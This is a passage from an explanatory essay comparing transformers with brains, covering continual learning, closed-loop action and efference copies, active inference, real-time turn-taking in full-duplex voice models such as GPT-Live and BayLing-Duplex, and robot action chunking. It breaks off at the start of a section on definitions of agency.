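where the sum runs over past experiences. If Ottilie's desk has the code (1, 0) and the printer has (0, 1), a query of (1, 0) retrieves only what was at the desk. This is attention without the softmax.

Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer of this kind, with a softmax and with position codes that it updated after each move. After training, some of its units resembled rodent place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and others resembled rodent grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points. The transformer performed much better than the original model.

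*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) goes further, arguing that the transformer is a close functional analogue of the hippocampus and that engineers are wrong to use transformers for tasks such as hearing and executive control. The mathematics doesn't support so broad a claim, because it applies to attention, whereas Behrouz and Mirrokni place a transformer's long-term knowledge in its feed-forward layers. Transformers also do well at many tasks outside the hippocampus's supposed speciality, including speech recognition.

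The analogy between the hippocampus and a transformer's keys and values is weakest for lasting memory. The hippocampus stores associations in synapses, where they outlast the event and can later train the cortex. Keys and values are temporary and never change the transformer's feed-forward weights.

### Models that keep learning

Behrouz and colleagues describe a standard transformer as having two extreme speeds of change, since attention adapts to every token and the feed-forward weights never change after training. Their design, Hope, adds intermediate speeds with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. For example, over 16,000 tokens, a block that updated every 500 tokens would change 32 times, while one that updated every 8,000 would change twice and keep older information for longer. Brains may also have intermediate speeds. *Thinking about thinking* proposes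 that the many small, easily changed synapses of the cortex hold temporary memories for hours, while fewer, larger ones store long-term memories.

In one test, models received material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated phrases from both into English. A model using ordinary in-context learning did far worse than when it had learned each language separately. Hope with three extra levels almost matched the ordinary model's results on the separate languages. The ordinary model's weights never changed, so its drop in performance must come from how it used the context, though Behrouz and colleagues call it catastrophic forgetting.

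Without standard attention, Hope is worse than a transformer at exact recall. In a test of finding the right item among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens of text, it scored 14.8% and the transformer scored 61.4%. A version of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8%. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting remains unsolved in general, and that a network with limited capacity has to forget some things to make room for others.

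Test-time training applies the next-token loss to the text that a model is processing. In the version by Tandon and colleagues, the model predicts each token and, after about every 1,000 tokens, takes one ordinary training step to reduce its average loss on them. It updates only feed-forward weights in the last quarter of its layers, and each of those layers has a second, fixed feed-forward part to protect earlier knowledge. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so the updated weights have to store any information from before that. A model with 3 billion parameters improved its predictions with longer contexts as much as a transformer with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times as fast as that transformer at 128,000 tokens.

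Tandon and colleagues compare the method to a student who forgets a lecturer's first word but keeps the intuition. Such compression may lose details like a colleague's name. The model also starts each new text with the same initial weights, so changes made on Monday would last until Friday only if the software saved them.

Regan and colleagues gave the Continuous Memory Machine separate short-term and long-term stores, drawing on complementary learning systems theory. In one test, the machine received a list of items and then one item from it, and gave the next item in the list with 99.95% accuracy. After training to sort lists of up to 16 items, it scored 72.1% on lists of 50, compared with 68.2% for a recurrent transformer. However, its "long-term" store is a table of activity that starts from the same values on every task. The machine's weights stay fixed after training, and it is not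 a language model.

None of these systems has been shown to accumulate knowledge over months of use while keeping its old abilities. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the publication Transformer, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. The forum post *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that existing techniques may bring lasting learning sooner than people expect.

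As far as developers have disclosed, the leading systems of 2026 still rely on long contexts, saved notes and summaries, and developers supply new weights when they release or update a model. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that developers disclose little about how often they update deployed models. Fixed weights make safety testing easier because testers examine the same network that people will later use. If every conversation changed the weights, test results might no longer describe the model people were using a few days later.

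## Acting on the world and sensing the result

When a language model gives someone directions to a station, its weights stay the same whether the person arrives or gets lost, and it usually receives no information about the outcome. An animal constantly senses the results of its actions. If a cat turns its head to the left, the scene starts shifting to the right in its field of view within milliseconds. Engineers call this a closed loop, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs and the system responds to the change.

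A thermostat can control a closed loop without intelligence. It switches on a heater, the heater warms the room, and the warmth makes the thermostat switch the heater off. In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) describe the brain as the controller in a much richer loop that runs through a body and an environment. They argue that some behaviour arises only from the brain, body and environment together, so nobody could predict it by studying the brain alone.

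Next-token training on recorded text has no such loop, because no prediction can change what the model reads next.

### Efference copies

An animal that moves has to distinguish the effects of its own movements from events in the world. When a fly turns left, the scene slides to the right across its eyes, as it would if the surroundings had rotated. A fly standing still reacts to a sliding scene by turning with it, which keeps its view stable. Yet this reflex doesn't cancel the turns the fly starts itself.

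In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system sends a copy of each movement command, the efference copy, to the sensory system, which subtracts the expected effect. When a fly turns 10 degrees to the left, it expects the scene to move 10 degrees to the right. If the scene does so, nothing remains to trigger the reflex that turns the fly to follow a moving scene. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how they tested the idea by rotating a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the movement it saw. After a 10-degree left turn, the fly now expected movement of 10 degrees to the right but sensed 10 degrees to the left, a difference of 20 degrees. The reflex made it turn further left, which increased the mismatch, so it kept circling. If voluntary movement switched the reflex off, the reversed view would not have had this effect.

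*A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) uses the broader term "corollary discharge" because the signal need not be an exact copy of the command. While a cricket chirps, a single neuron damps the cells that respond to sound. People's auditory cortex also responds less when they say "ah" than when they later hear a recording of it. The reduction disappears if experimenters distort the voice as the person speaks, so the signal seems to carry a prediction of how the voice should sound. More than a dozen studies have found a smaller reduction in people who have schizophrenia or are at high risk of psychosis, which may help explain why some patients attribute their own thoughts to someone else.

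These signals reach much of the brain. Rao and colleagues cite mouse recordings in which activity in most of the cortical areas imaged, including sensory ones, revealed an upcoming movement 25 milliseconds before it began.

### Active inference

Active inference extends predictive coding to movement. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name, describes the basic assumption that an organism can reduce the mismatch between its model and the world by changing either one. In the notation of predictive coding, the error is I − Ur, where I is the input and Ur is the prediction. Perception reduces the error by changing the estimate r, and action reduces it by changing the input I.

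Suppose someone expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but their hand is empty. They could resolve this mismatch by dropping the expectation or by picking up the cup. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, the researcher Kulveit explains that the brain would work out which muscle positions are most likely given that the hand will soon hold the cup. The muscles then contract until they match this prediction.

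A system that only reduced prediction error might settle for very predictable surroundings, such as a dark room. Proponents therefore assume that some predictions are fixed. If the body's predicted temperature is fixed at 37 °C and its measured temperature is 36 °C, the error lasts until the person shivers or puts on a coat. Filan questioned treating perception and action alike, because looking at a picture of one's hand holding a cup would also reduce the error, yet people who want tea pick up the cup. Kulveit replied that people can normally tell a picture from their own hand, and that eyes and muscles differ mainly at the edge of the body, where a muscle can change to match a prediction but a light-sensing cell can't. He considers it fairly uncontroversial in neuroscience that brains predict their input, but says neuroscientists disagree about whether the same machinery controls action.

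### Kittens on a carousel

Moving can be a way of gathering information. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* credits the point to Johann Georg Steinbuch (born 1770), who noticed that people can't recognise an object such as a spoon if it rolls around in a hand they keep still.

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals need to move themselves to learn to use their eyes. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its harness pulled the other along in a basket through the same movements. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten changed its view with its own steps. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the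 deep side, while the carried kittens showed no sign of distinguishing the two.

In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether the carried kittens had become less willing to move. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. The kittens passed the cliff test only with the eye they had used while walking, so a general reluctance to move can't explain the failures.

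Attention is a more serious alternative explanation. Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel experiment, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that carried kittens fail because they have little reason to look around. They gave some carried kittens toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to judge depth. But the kittens could still move their heads, so what they saw depended partly on their own actions. Together, the experiments show that moving oneself greatly helps learning, but not that an animal has to walk to learn depth.

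The mouse visual cortex responds to a mismatch between what the animal sees and how it runs. Widmer, O'Toole and colleagues (2022), in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, cite earlier work in which mice raised without any link between running and vision lacked these responses, then developed them after experiencing the link. In their own experiment, they removed NMDA receptors, which many synapses need in order to strengthen, from the visual cortex on one side of the brain before the mice had seen anything. The mice then spent six two-hour sessions in a virtual corridor that moved as they ran. When the corridor froze for a second, the altered side responded less than the other. Removing the receptors from normally raised adults made no such difference. The visual cortex thus appears to learn early on what the animal should see as it moves, and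 doesn't need the receptors to retain this.

### Neurons playing Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested a closed loop without an animal. They grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. *Playing Brains* puts the number at about a million cells per chip. They connected the chip to a simulation of Pong, in which a paddle must intercept a ball. Pulses at eight electrodes indicated where the ball was. Activity in some parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

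The researchers gave the cells no conventional reward. Based on the theory of active inference, they expected the cells to avoid activity that led to unpredictable input. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst of pulses. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human neurons, but not in four controls.

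| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Chips with nutrient fluid and no cells | A bias in the electronics |
| Neurons that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball | Improvement from the cells' activity alone |
| Random noise from a computer moving the paddle | Chance |
| Living cells that are not neurons and are electrically inactive | An effect of any living tissue |

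The group then varied the feedback over 486 sessions. One set of cultures received the usual feedback. A second set received an equally long silence instead, after which the ball restarted. For a third set, the ball kept bouncing after a miss, so the cells still received its position but their activity no longer affected what they sensed. Information about the ball was not enough on its own, since only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over time.

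This is good evidence that feedback changes how the cells behave, but weaker evidence that active inference explains why. Kagan and colleagues used the disorder (entropy) of the cells' activity as a stand-in for surprise. This entropy rose after random stimulation, as they predicted, but rose even more after silence, which produced no significant learning. They caution that disorder in the culture need not match the unpredictability of its input. A simpler explanation would be that random pulses disrupt whatever pattern of activity led to a miss, while a hit leaves the pattern intact. Successful patterns would then last longer even if the cells predicted nothing.

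Most of the public argument was about the word "sentience". Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers signed a critical letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023). They denied trying to create a media buzz, said they had meant the word in a modest, technical sense, and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

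The cultures may well meet the published definition of sentience, but a bacterium that adapts to the sugar around it might meet it too. Most readers take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not measure. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the results were "super cool" but described them as simple circuit responses.

### Whether a text model already acts

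Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Generating meaning*, argue that the closed loop of acting and sensing the result is essential to genuine understanding. They accept that brains and language models both have generative models, which can predict their own input. But an animal learns its model by acting to stay alive, and each action tests the model. The article's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), add that learning this way gives living things a sense that things matter, and that their later knowledge builds on this sense. *Shared worlds, shared minds* makes a similar argument about perception, noting that an action such as an eye movement comes before almost every sensation.

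Rao and colleagues give the example of a ripe avocado. A language model can write "This avocado is soft", but it has never pressed one and felt it give, so they think its understanding of softness is superficial.

The kitten and mouse experiments support part of this argument, since they show that acting helps animals learn to use their senses, but they don't test whether words get their meaning this way. People blind from birth know a good deal about colours, and must have learned much of it from language. Pezzulo and colleagues could reply that a blind person, unlike a language model, has a lifetime of touching and moving to connect the words to. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much experience of the world a system needs before it can learn the rest from text.

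Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, responded to an early version of the argument. In their view, a language model already acts, because its outputs affect the world. People publish its text and carry out plans it has written, other software uses its output as input, and its explanations influence how people think. Some of these effects eventually appear in the text that developers use to train later models. What language models lack is fast feedback, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close in three ways, which they listed from the loosest to the tightest:

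1. Developers train the next model on web text that includes the current model's outputs.
2. Developers collect users' conversations with a model and use them to fine-tune later versions of it.
3. A model learns continuously, with its outputs and the users' replies directly changing its weights.

Kulveit told Filan that many models from other companies already called themselves ChatGPT, presumably because their training text contained so many conversations with it.

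Kulveit and colleagues predict that language models will become more like agents if they can sense the results of their actions. The models would learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if no developer intended this. Kulveit and colleagues also expect this feedback to make the models more aware of themselves. Similarly, a person who could see only the footage from dozens of security cameras might struggle to find themselves on the screens, but could do it quickly by waving a hand and looking for the movement.

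Filan asked why the loop isn't closed already, given that each token a model writes becomes part of its input. Kulveit agreed that this is a loop, but said that it doesn't change what the model has learned. He also guessed that a system trained mostly without a loop would have difficulty learning about cause and effect later. Similarly, Hein's group found that kittens that had first spent time in the basket later needed many more hours of walking to learn a simple response to an approaching surface, though they did learn it.

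### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes to explain an error that a model can make when it learns by watching and then has to act. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

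The model becomes a perfect predictor of the expert. Whenever the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. Now suppose that the model has to choose for itself and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is in box 1 as

(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or in box 2. The model is now certain that it will find the prize, and it would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2. But its own choice was random, so it had a probability of ½ of opening box 1 wherever the prize was. The correct calculation is

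(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. More records of the same kind would not correct it, because the expert knew the answer in all of them. The model has to treat its own choices as interventions, which give it no evidence about the world until it sees their results.

The error can also stop a model from learning by trial and error. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At first, the model gives each machine a 20% probability of being the best. If it chooses machine 3 and treats its own choice as an expert's, that machine's probability rises to 60%. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls to 33%, still above the original 20%. The model should have counted only the result, which would have lowered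 the probability from 20% to about 8%. In one simulated run, a model that made this mistake chose machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns, won five times and never tried the best machine.

For a language model, the hidden information is whatever the writers of its training text knew. A precise date in an encyclopedia usually means that the writer looked it up. If a model invents a date, the rest of its answer may rely on that date as if someone had looked it up. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people attribute their own actions to an outside force.

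Ortega and colleagues note that efference copies help brains avoid the same confusion. A chatbot's software marks which parts of a conversation the model wrote, but the model still has to learn that its own statements are weaker evidence. Ortega and colleagues' solution is to let the model make its own choices during training, then show it what the expert would have done at that point. The problem also shrinks if the model's input includes what the expert knew, as it could if the boxes were transparent.

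### Tools, practice and robots

Tool use fully closes the loop while a model is running, because what the model writes affects the input it receives next. When a model working as a programming agent writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the context window. If the result is an error message, the model can respond to it in its next command. This can also correct a self-delusion, because a program that relies on an invented function will fail.

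Reinforcement learning in environments closes the loop between acting and sensing during training too. The model tries to complete a task, for example on a simulated computer, and a program checks the outcome. In 2023 Kulveit and colleagues counted this as only a minimal closing of the loop, because actions after deployment still didn't feed back into training. Reinforcement learning has grown so much since then that the leading systems can no longer be described as "trained only on text that others wrote".

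Rao and colleagues still call such outputs "pseudo-actions". They propose separating prediction from the choice of actions, with a controller that would send efference copies to the predicting part. A single network could in principle learn the results of its actions, but the usual training does little to teach this directly. Developers generally leave a tool's output out of the loss, so the weights change according to whether the whole attempt succeeded, not whether the model correctly predicted what each command would do. The mice in the virtual corridor appear to have learned this kind of prediction.

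Transformers can also control robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 represented the movements of a robot arm as tokens, so a network that could answer questions about a picture could also act on what the picture showed. After each movement, the camera supplied a new image. These models learn largely from recordings of people operating robots, so their training is mostly open-loop even though they act in a closed loop. If the operator could see an obstacle that the camera missed, the recording has the same gap as the records of the two boxes. Some developers now also train robot models on the robots' own attempts. Park and colleagues call the results of copying human demonstrations promising, but note that these models don't work like a brain internally.

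A programming agent learns the effect of a command only from the result the software returns, whereas an animal gets a continuous stream of information from its eyes, skin, muscles and joints, including about effects it wasn't looking for. The results of an animal's actions also affect its body, which is what Pezzulo and colleagues mean by things mattering to it. When a cat misjudges a jump, its synapses can start to change straight away. A robot with fixed weights can detect a miss and try again, but once the failure has left its context window, it is likely to repeat the mistake until its developers retrain it.

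## Interaction in real time

A programming agent can send a command and resume when the result arrives. The model computes nothing in between, which is harmless for most commands. In a conversation or on a moving robot, events continue while the model waits or computes, so it matters whether the model has information about how much time has passed.

### Time between messages

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the next bus leaves in ten minutes. The user then writes "Do I have time for a coffee?" The model receives the same tokens whether this question comes ten seconds or an hour later. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) call the wait between messages the standby state. The model can't infer the wait from the length of the next message, because a user may spend minutes on five words or paste in a thousand at once.

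A model can work out durations only from evidence in the text, and its own output is a better guide because software generates tokens at a fairly steady rate. Wang and colleagues showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. When the prompt stated only that the speed was constant, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time. When the prompt gave token counts and contradictory timestamps, so that the longer response had taken less time, a model with 7 billion parameters got only 13% right, while one trained to reason at length got 99%.

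The obvious remedy, a timestamp on every message, does not fully solve the problem. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested it in 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations, which rarely change, to share prices. People judged whether an assistant should look something up again or rely on an earlier result, and each model's score measured how well its choices matched theirs. Random choices would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%, and most looked things up more often whether or not people thought it necessary.

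All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Cheng and colleagues greatly improved the open models they tested by training them further on such judgements, so the fault seems to lie in what the models had learned and not in the transformer. *ChronoState* (2026) instead feeds the elapsed time to a model with fixed weights through a hidden channel, outside the text of the prompt.

### How people answer so quickly

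People often answer a question almost as soon as it ends. In 2009 Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes/no questions in ten languages. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* reports a typical gap of about 200 milliseconds in sign languages too, and notes that this is roughly the fastest a person can react to an expected signal.

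Preparing to speak takes much longer than the usual gap between turns. According to Meyer's *Timing in Conversation* (2023), naming a drawing of a common object takes 600 to 800 milliseconds, and a simple sentence can take a second or more. Anyone who waited for the end of a question before preparing an answer would leave gaps several times longer than usual.

Stephen Levinson and Francisco Torreira proposed in 2015 that people plan their replies while they are still listening. In their model, a listener works out what kind of reply the speaker wants and roughly what the turn is about, often well before the turn ends. For example, a customer in a café can start to prepare an order after hearing only "What can". The listener then holds the reply until they predict that the turn is about to end.

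Sara Bögels and colleagues tested whether people start planning an answer while still listening to the question. They asked quiz questions in which the key clue, such as "007" for James Bond, came either in the middle or at the end. People answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early, which is consistent with planning while listening. Even with the early clue, answers took 650 milliseconds on average, and Meyer suggests that people had not finished preparing when the question ended. When Ruth Corps and colleagues asked questions with very predictable endings, people answered after just over 200 milliseconds.

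People plan more slowly and make more errors when they plan while listening, which may be why they do not always start as early as they could. In one experiment, people heard a description of four objects and then had to describe four others, which they could see from the start. Their eye movements showed that they usually began to plan only when the other speaker was about to name the last object.

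The contrast between 200 and 600 milliseconds also exaggerates the puzzle somewhat. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* notes that many turns in real conversation are just "mm-hm" or begin with a filler, which presumably needs little preparation. The 200-millisecond gap is not constant either. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half the silences in recorded conversations in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, last more than 0.9 seconds.

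### From turn detectors to full-duplex models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the original ChatGPT Voice ran three models in sequence. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second, a language model, wrote a reply, and the third turned the reply into speech. Before it could answer, the system had to determine that the user had finished speaking. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that it used a tiny model called a turn detector to do this.

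A turn detector that relies on silence works poorly at any setting. Waiting for half a second of silence makes it impossible to reply within 200 milliseconds, however fast the other models are, while waiting for only a tenth of a second cuts people off whenever they stop to think. A delay that suits most English speakers might also be too short for speakers of Garrwa. OpenAI's next system, Advanced Voice Mode, processed and generated sound in a single model, which preserved tone of voice and saved time, but it still depended on a turn detector.

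A full-duplex model needs no such detector because it takes in sound while producing it. In 2024, the French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi, which it called the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. Moshi processes the user's voice and its own as parallel streams and generates the text of what it is about to say alongside them.

A later model shows how little this requires of the transformer. Fang, Guo and Feng (2026), in *BayLing-Duplex*, started from a turn-based speech model with 9 billion parameters and added no new parts. Their system works in blocks of 0.8 seconds:

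1. Software converts the incoming sound into tokens, one for every 80 milliseconds, whether or not the user is speaking.
2. After ten of these tokens, the model generates five text tokens and ten tokens of its own speech.
3. A decoder plays the speech while the next block of the user's sound arrives.

The model stays quiet by generating a text token that stands for silence, and takes its turn by generating one that marks the start of a reply. It now decides when to speak through next-token prediction. A two-second pause by the user now adds 25 tokens to the model's input, so the input reflects the pause without any timestamp.

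Fang and colleagues trained BayLing-Duplex on 400,000 synthetic dialogues, then trained it further to prefer well-timed replies to late ones. It began its reply within three seconds in 92% of tests, compared with 72% for Moshi. When the user interrupted, it stopped after an average of 1.1 seconds, compared with 2.1 for Moshi. Both models are slow by human standards. New sound can affect BayLing-Duplex only once per block, and in its training dialogues the assistant always waited 0.8 seconds before replying. Shorter blocks would allow faster reactions, but Fang and colleagues note that very short ones leave too little room for text and make the timing erratic.

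### Thinking Machines' interaction model

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (May 2026) introduced a much larger system of this kind. Its transformer has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. The company calls its slices micro-turns, and each lasts 200 milliseconds. For each slice, the model processes sound, video and text, then generates speech and text. Five slices of input arrive every second, even when the user says nothing. The model can translate while someone is still speaking, and can speak unprompted in response to what the camera shows.

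This pace leaves little time for hard questions, so the company added a second, background model for reasoning, web browsing and other tools. If a user who is cooking asks how to replace an ingredient, the first model can pass the question to the background model, keep talking about the next step and bring in the answer when it is ready. Both models work from the same context.

*Built-In Conversational Interactivity* compares the system with two rivals. FD-bench is a set of tests for spoken interaction. One version measures the delay before a reply, and another scores how well a model handles interruptions, remarks such as "uh huh", and background speech.

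| Test | Thinking Machines | OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a reply | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 0.57 s |
| Interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning and following instructions over several turns | 43.4% | 48.5% | 36.1% |
| Reasoning about spoken problems | 96.5% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

The competing models' delays are for their lowest reasoning settings, while their other scores are for higher ones. GPT-Realtime-2 had a delay of 1.18 seconds at its lowest setting, but its narrow lead in the third row came from its slowest. The interaction model avoids most of this trade-off between speed and reasoning by passing longer reasoning to its partner model.

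Thinking Machines Lab argues that interactivity has to be part of the model, because general methods tend to overtake components that engineers build by hand. Its results support this for turn detectors. But engineers also designed the split between a quick model and a slow one, even though the company trains the two together. The company also has larger interaction models that it can't yet run fast enough for conversation, which suggests that computing speed now limits these models more than the method does.

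### GPT-Live

OpenAI brought full-duplex speech to a mass audience on 8 July 2026, when it made GPT-Live the basis of ChatGPT Voice. The model's output determines many times a second whether it speaks, waits, interrupts or calls a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, which a turn-based system would have to treat as a separate turn. It also passes harder work to a background model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. *DuplexOmni* (2026), published a month earlier, has the same division between an interaction layer and a thinking layer.

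Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI prevents interruptions in the speech. Audio travels on a separate path, so a slow web search delays only the search result. When a call begins, the software also opens a session with the background model and has it process the conversation so far, which saves time on the first difficult question.

During a long call, the context grows until the software has to shorten it. Changing earlier tokens makes the stored keys and values useless, and recomputing them would interrupt the conversation. The software therefore prepares a second copy of the model with the shortened context while the first copy continues to talk, then switches to it.

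ChatGPT's display and safety systems still need separate messages, so as overlapping speech arrives, software divides it into turns for the conversation record. The wording of the latest message, and even the speaker it is attributed to, can change until one speaker has talked for long enough.

According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% and Advanced Voice Mode 0.7%. These gains come largely from GPT-5.5, so they are weak evidence about timing. Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 in 75.7% of matched conversations lasting 5 to 10 minutes, though better answers, as well as timing, may have influenced them.

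OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) has more direct evidence. GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a benchmark of pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems. OpenAI has not published the model's design, but GPT-Live evidently still relies on attention, since the system stores attention keys and values.

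### Robots in a moving world

A robot that reacts late may drop what it is holding. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of π0, a model with 3 billion parameters that is meant to send a robot 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. On a powerful desktop graphics card, it needs 46 milliseconds to process its input before computing any movement. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, took 321 milliseconds even after other researchers had optimised it for speed, and a robot controlled at 50 commands a second would need 16 commands in that time.

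Developers deal with this by having the model produce a whole sequence of movements, called an action chunk, at once. The simplest robots carry out a chunk, stop, and wait for the next. Others compute the next chunk while the current one is running, but the two may conflict. For example, the old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. A sudden switch would jerk the arm, and averaging the two plans could steer it into the obstacle.

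Black and colleagues solve this with real-time chunking. If computing a new chunk takes 16 steps, the robot carries out the next 16 movements of the old chunk in the meantime. The method fixes these movements as the start of the new chunk, and the model fills in the rest, following the old plan less closely in later steps. A robot using this method could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it completed the same motion 20% faster than one that paused between chunks.

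A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, as *FASTER* (2026) points out. Suppose a cup starts to tip just after the camera takes an image, and the model needs 320 milliseconds to compute each chunk of movements. The chunk it is already computing can't take the tipping into account. The next one can, but it won't be ready until about 640 milliseconds after the cup starts to tip. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which committing to more movements in advance gives the model longer to compute but delays feedback.

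Some systems use prediction to compensate for delays. *VLASH* (2025) adds the movements already under way to the robot's present position, so that the model plans from where the arm will be. If the arm is at 10 centimetres and has two more 1-centimetre movements to make, the model plans from 12 centimetres. An efference copy makes something similar possible in an animal. But the robot's position does not show whether someone else has moved a cup, and *EagleVLA* (2026) notes that the method works less well as delays grow. *FutureRTC* (2026) therefore also predicts what the robot will observe by the time it acts.

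Another solution is to divide the work between a slow model and a fast one. The company Figure announced such a system, Helix, for its humanoid robots in February 2025. In Helix, a model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second, and one with 80 million parameters issues commands 200 times a second. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) uses a similar division. Its fast part replans at every step from the robot's current state and the slow part's latest finished output. Single models are also getting faster. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) computes a chunk in 80 milliseconds on the same kind of desktop card.

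Brains face the same difficulty, because signals take time to travel, so an animal's information about the world is always slightly old. Nervous systems also combine fast and slow control. When something suddenly stretches an arm muscle, a reflex through the spinal cord responds within about 50 milliseconds, well before the person could move deliberately.

### Speed or principle

The pause between messages is evidently not inherent to the transformer, since Fang and colleagues removed it with new training data and a new way of arranging the tokens. Dividing the input into time slices can also preserve finer timing, because the tokens for a slice can encode when a sound occurred within it. However, the model can't react before the slice ends. With slices of 200 milliseconds, that delay is comparable to a human reaction time, and faster hardware would allow shorter slices.

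Bandwidth is a larger gap. BayLing-Duplex handles 25 tokens every 0.8 seconds, or 112,500 an hour, for a single conversation without video. A standard transformer stores keys and values for all of them, so GPT-Live has to keep shortening its context. NVIDIA found that adding video lowered perception scores in every model family it tested, and that none of the systems used video for both the timing and the content of speech.

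Clocked updating on a larger scale may remain a difference in kind. An interruption cannot affect BayLing-Duplex until it completes its current block, and the fast part of a robot's controller may have to wait for the slow part to finish a result. A cortical area, by contrast, can pass on a rough estimate while still refining it. The difference should matter less as the time slices get shorter, and none of these experiments tests whether any behaviour depends on it.

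A full-duplex model's sense of time also depends on software that delivers each slice on schedule. When the user hangs up, the slices stop, and the model receives no tokens until the next call, whether that comes an hour or a month later. Developers could leave a session running overnight, but they would be paying to process silence. A person continues to get hungry and tired after a call, and may think of a better answer before the next one.

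## What the differences imply for agency

An agent is a system that acts to achieve goals. Some biologists and philosophers think that only a system that maintains itself, as living things do, can be an agent, which would exclude every current language model. Others would call a model an agent if it keeps repairing a program until the program works. The two sides often disagree only about what counts as an agent, not about what the model does. Agency is also a separate question from consciousness, since a bacterium swimming towards sugar might be pursuing a goal without feeling anything.

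### Three definitions

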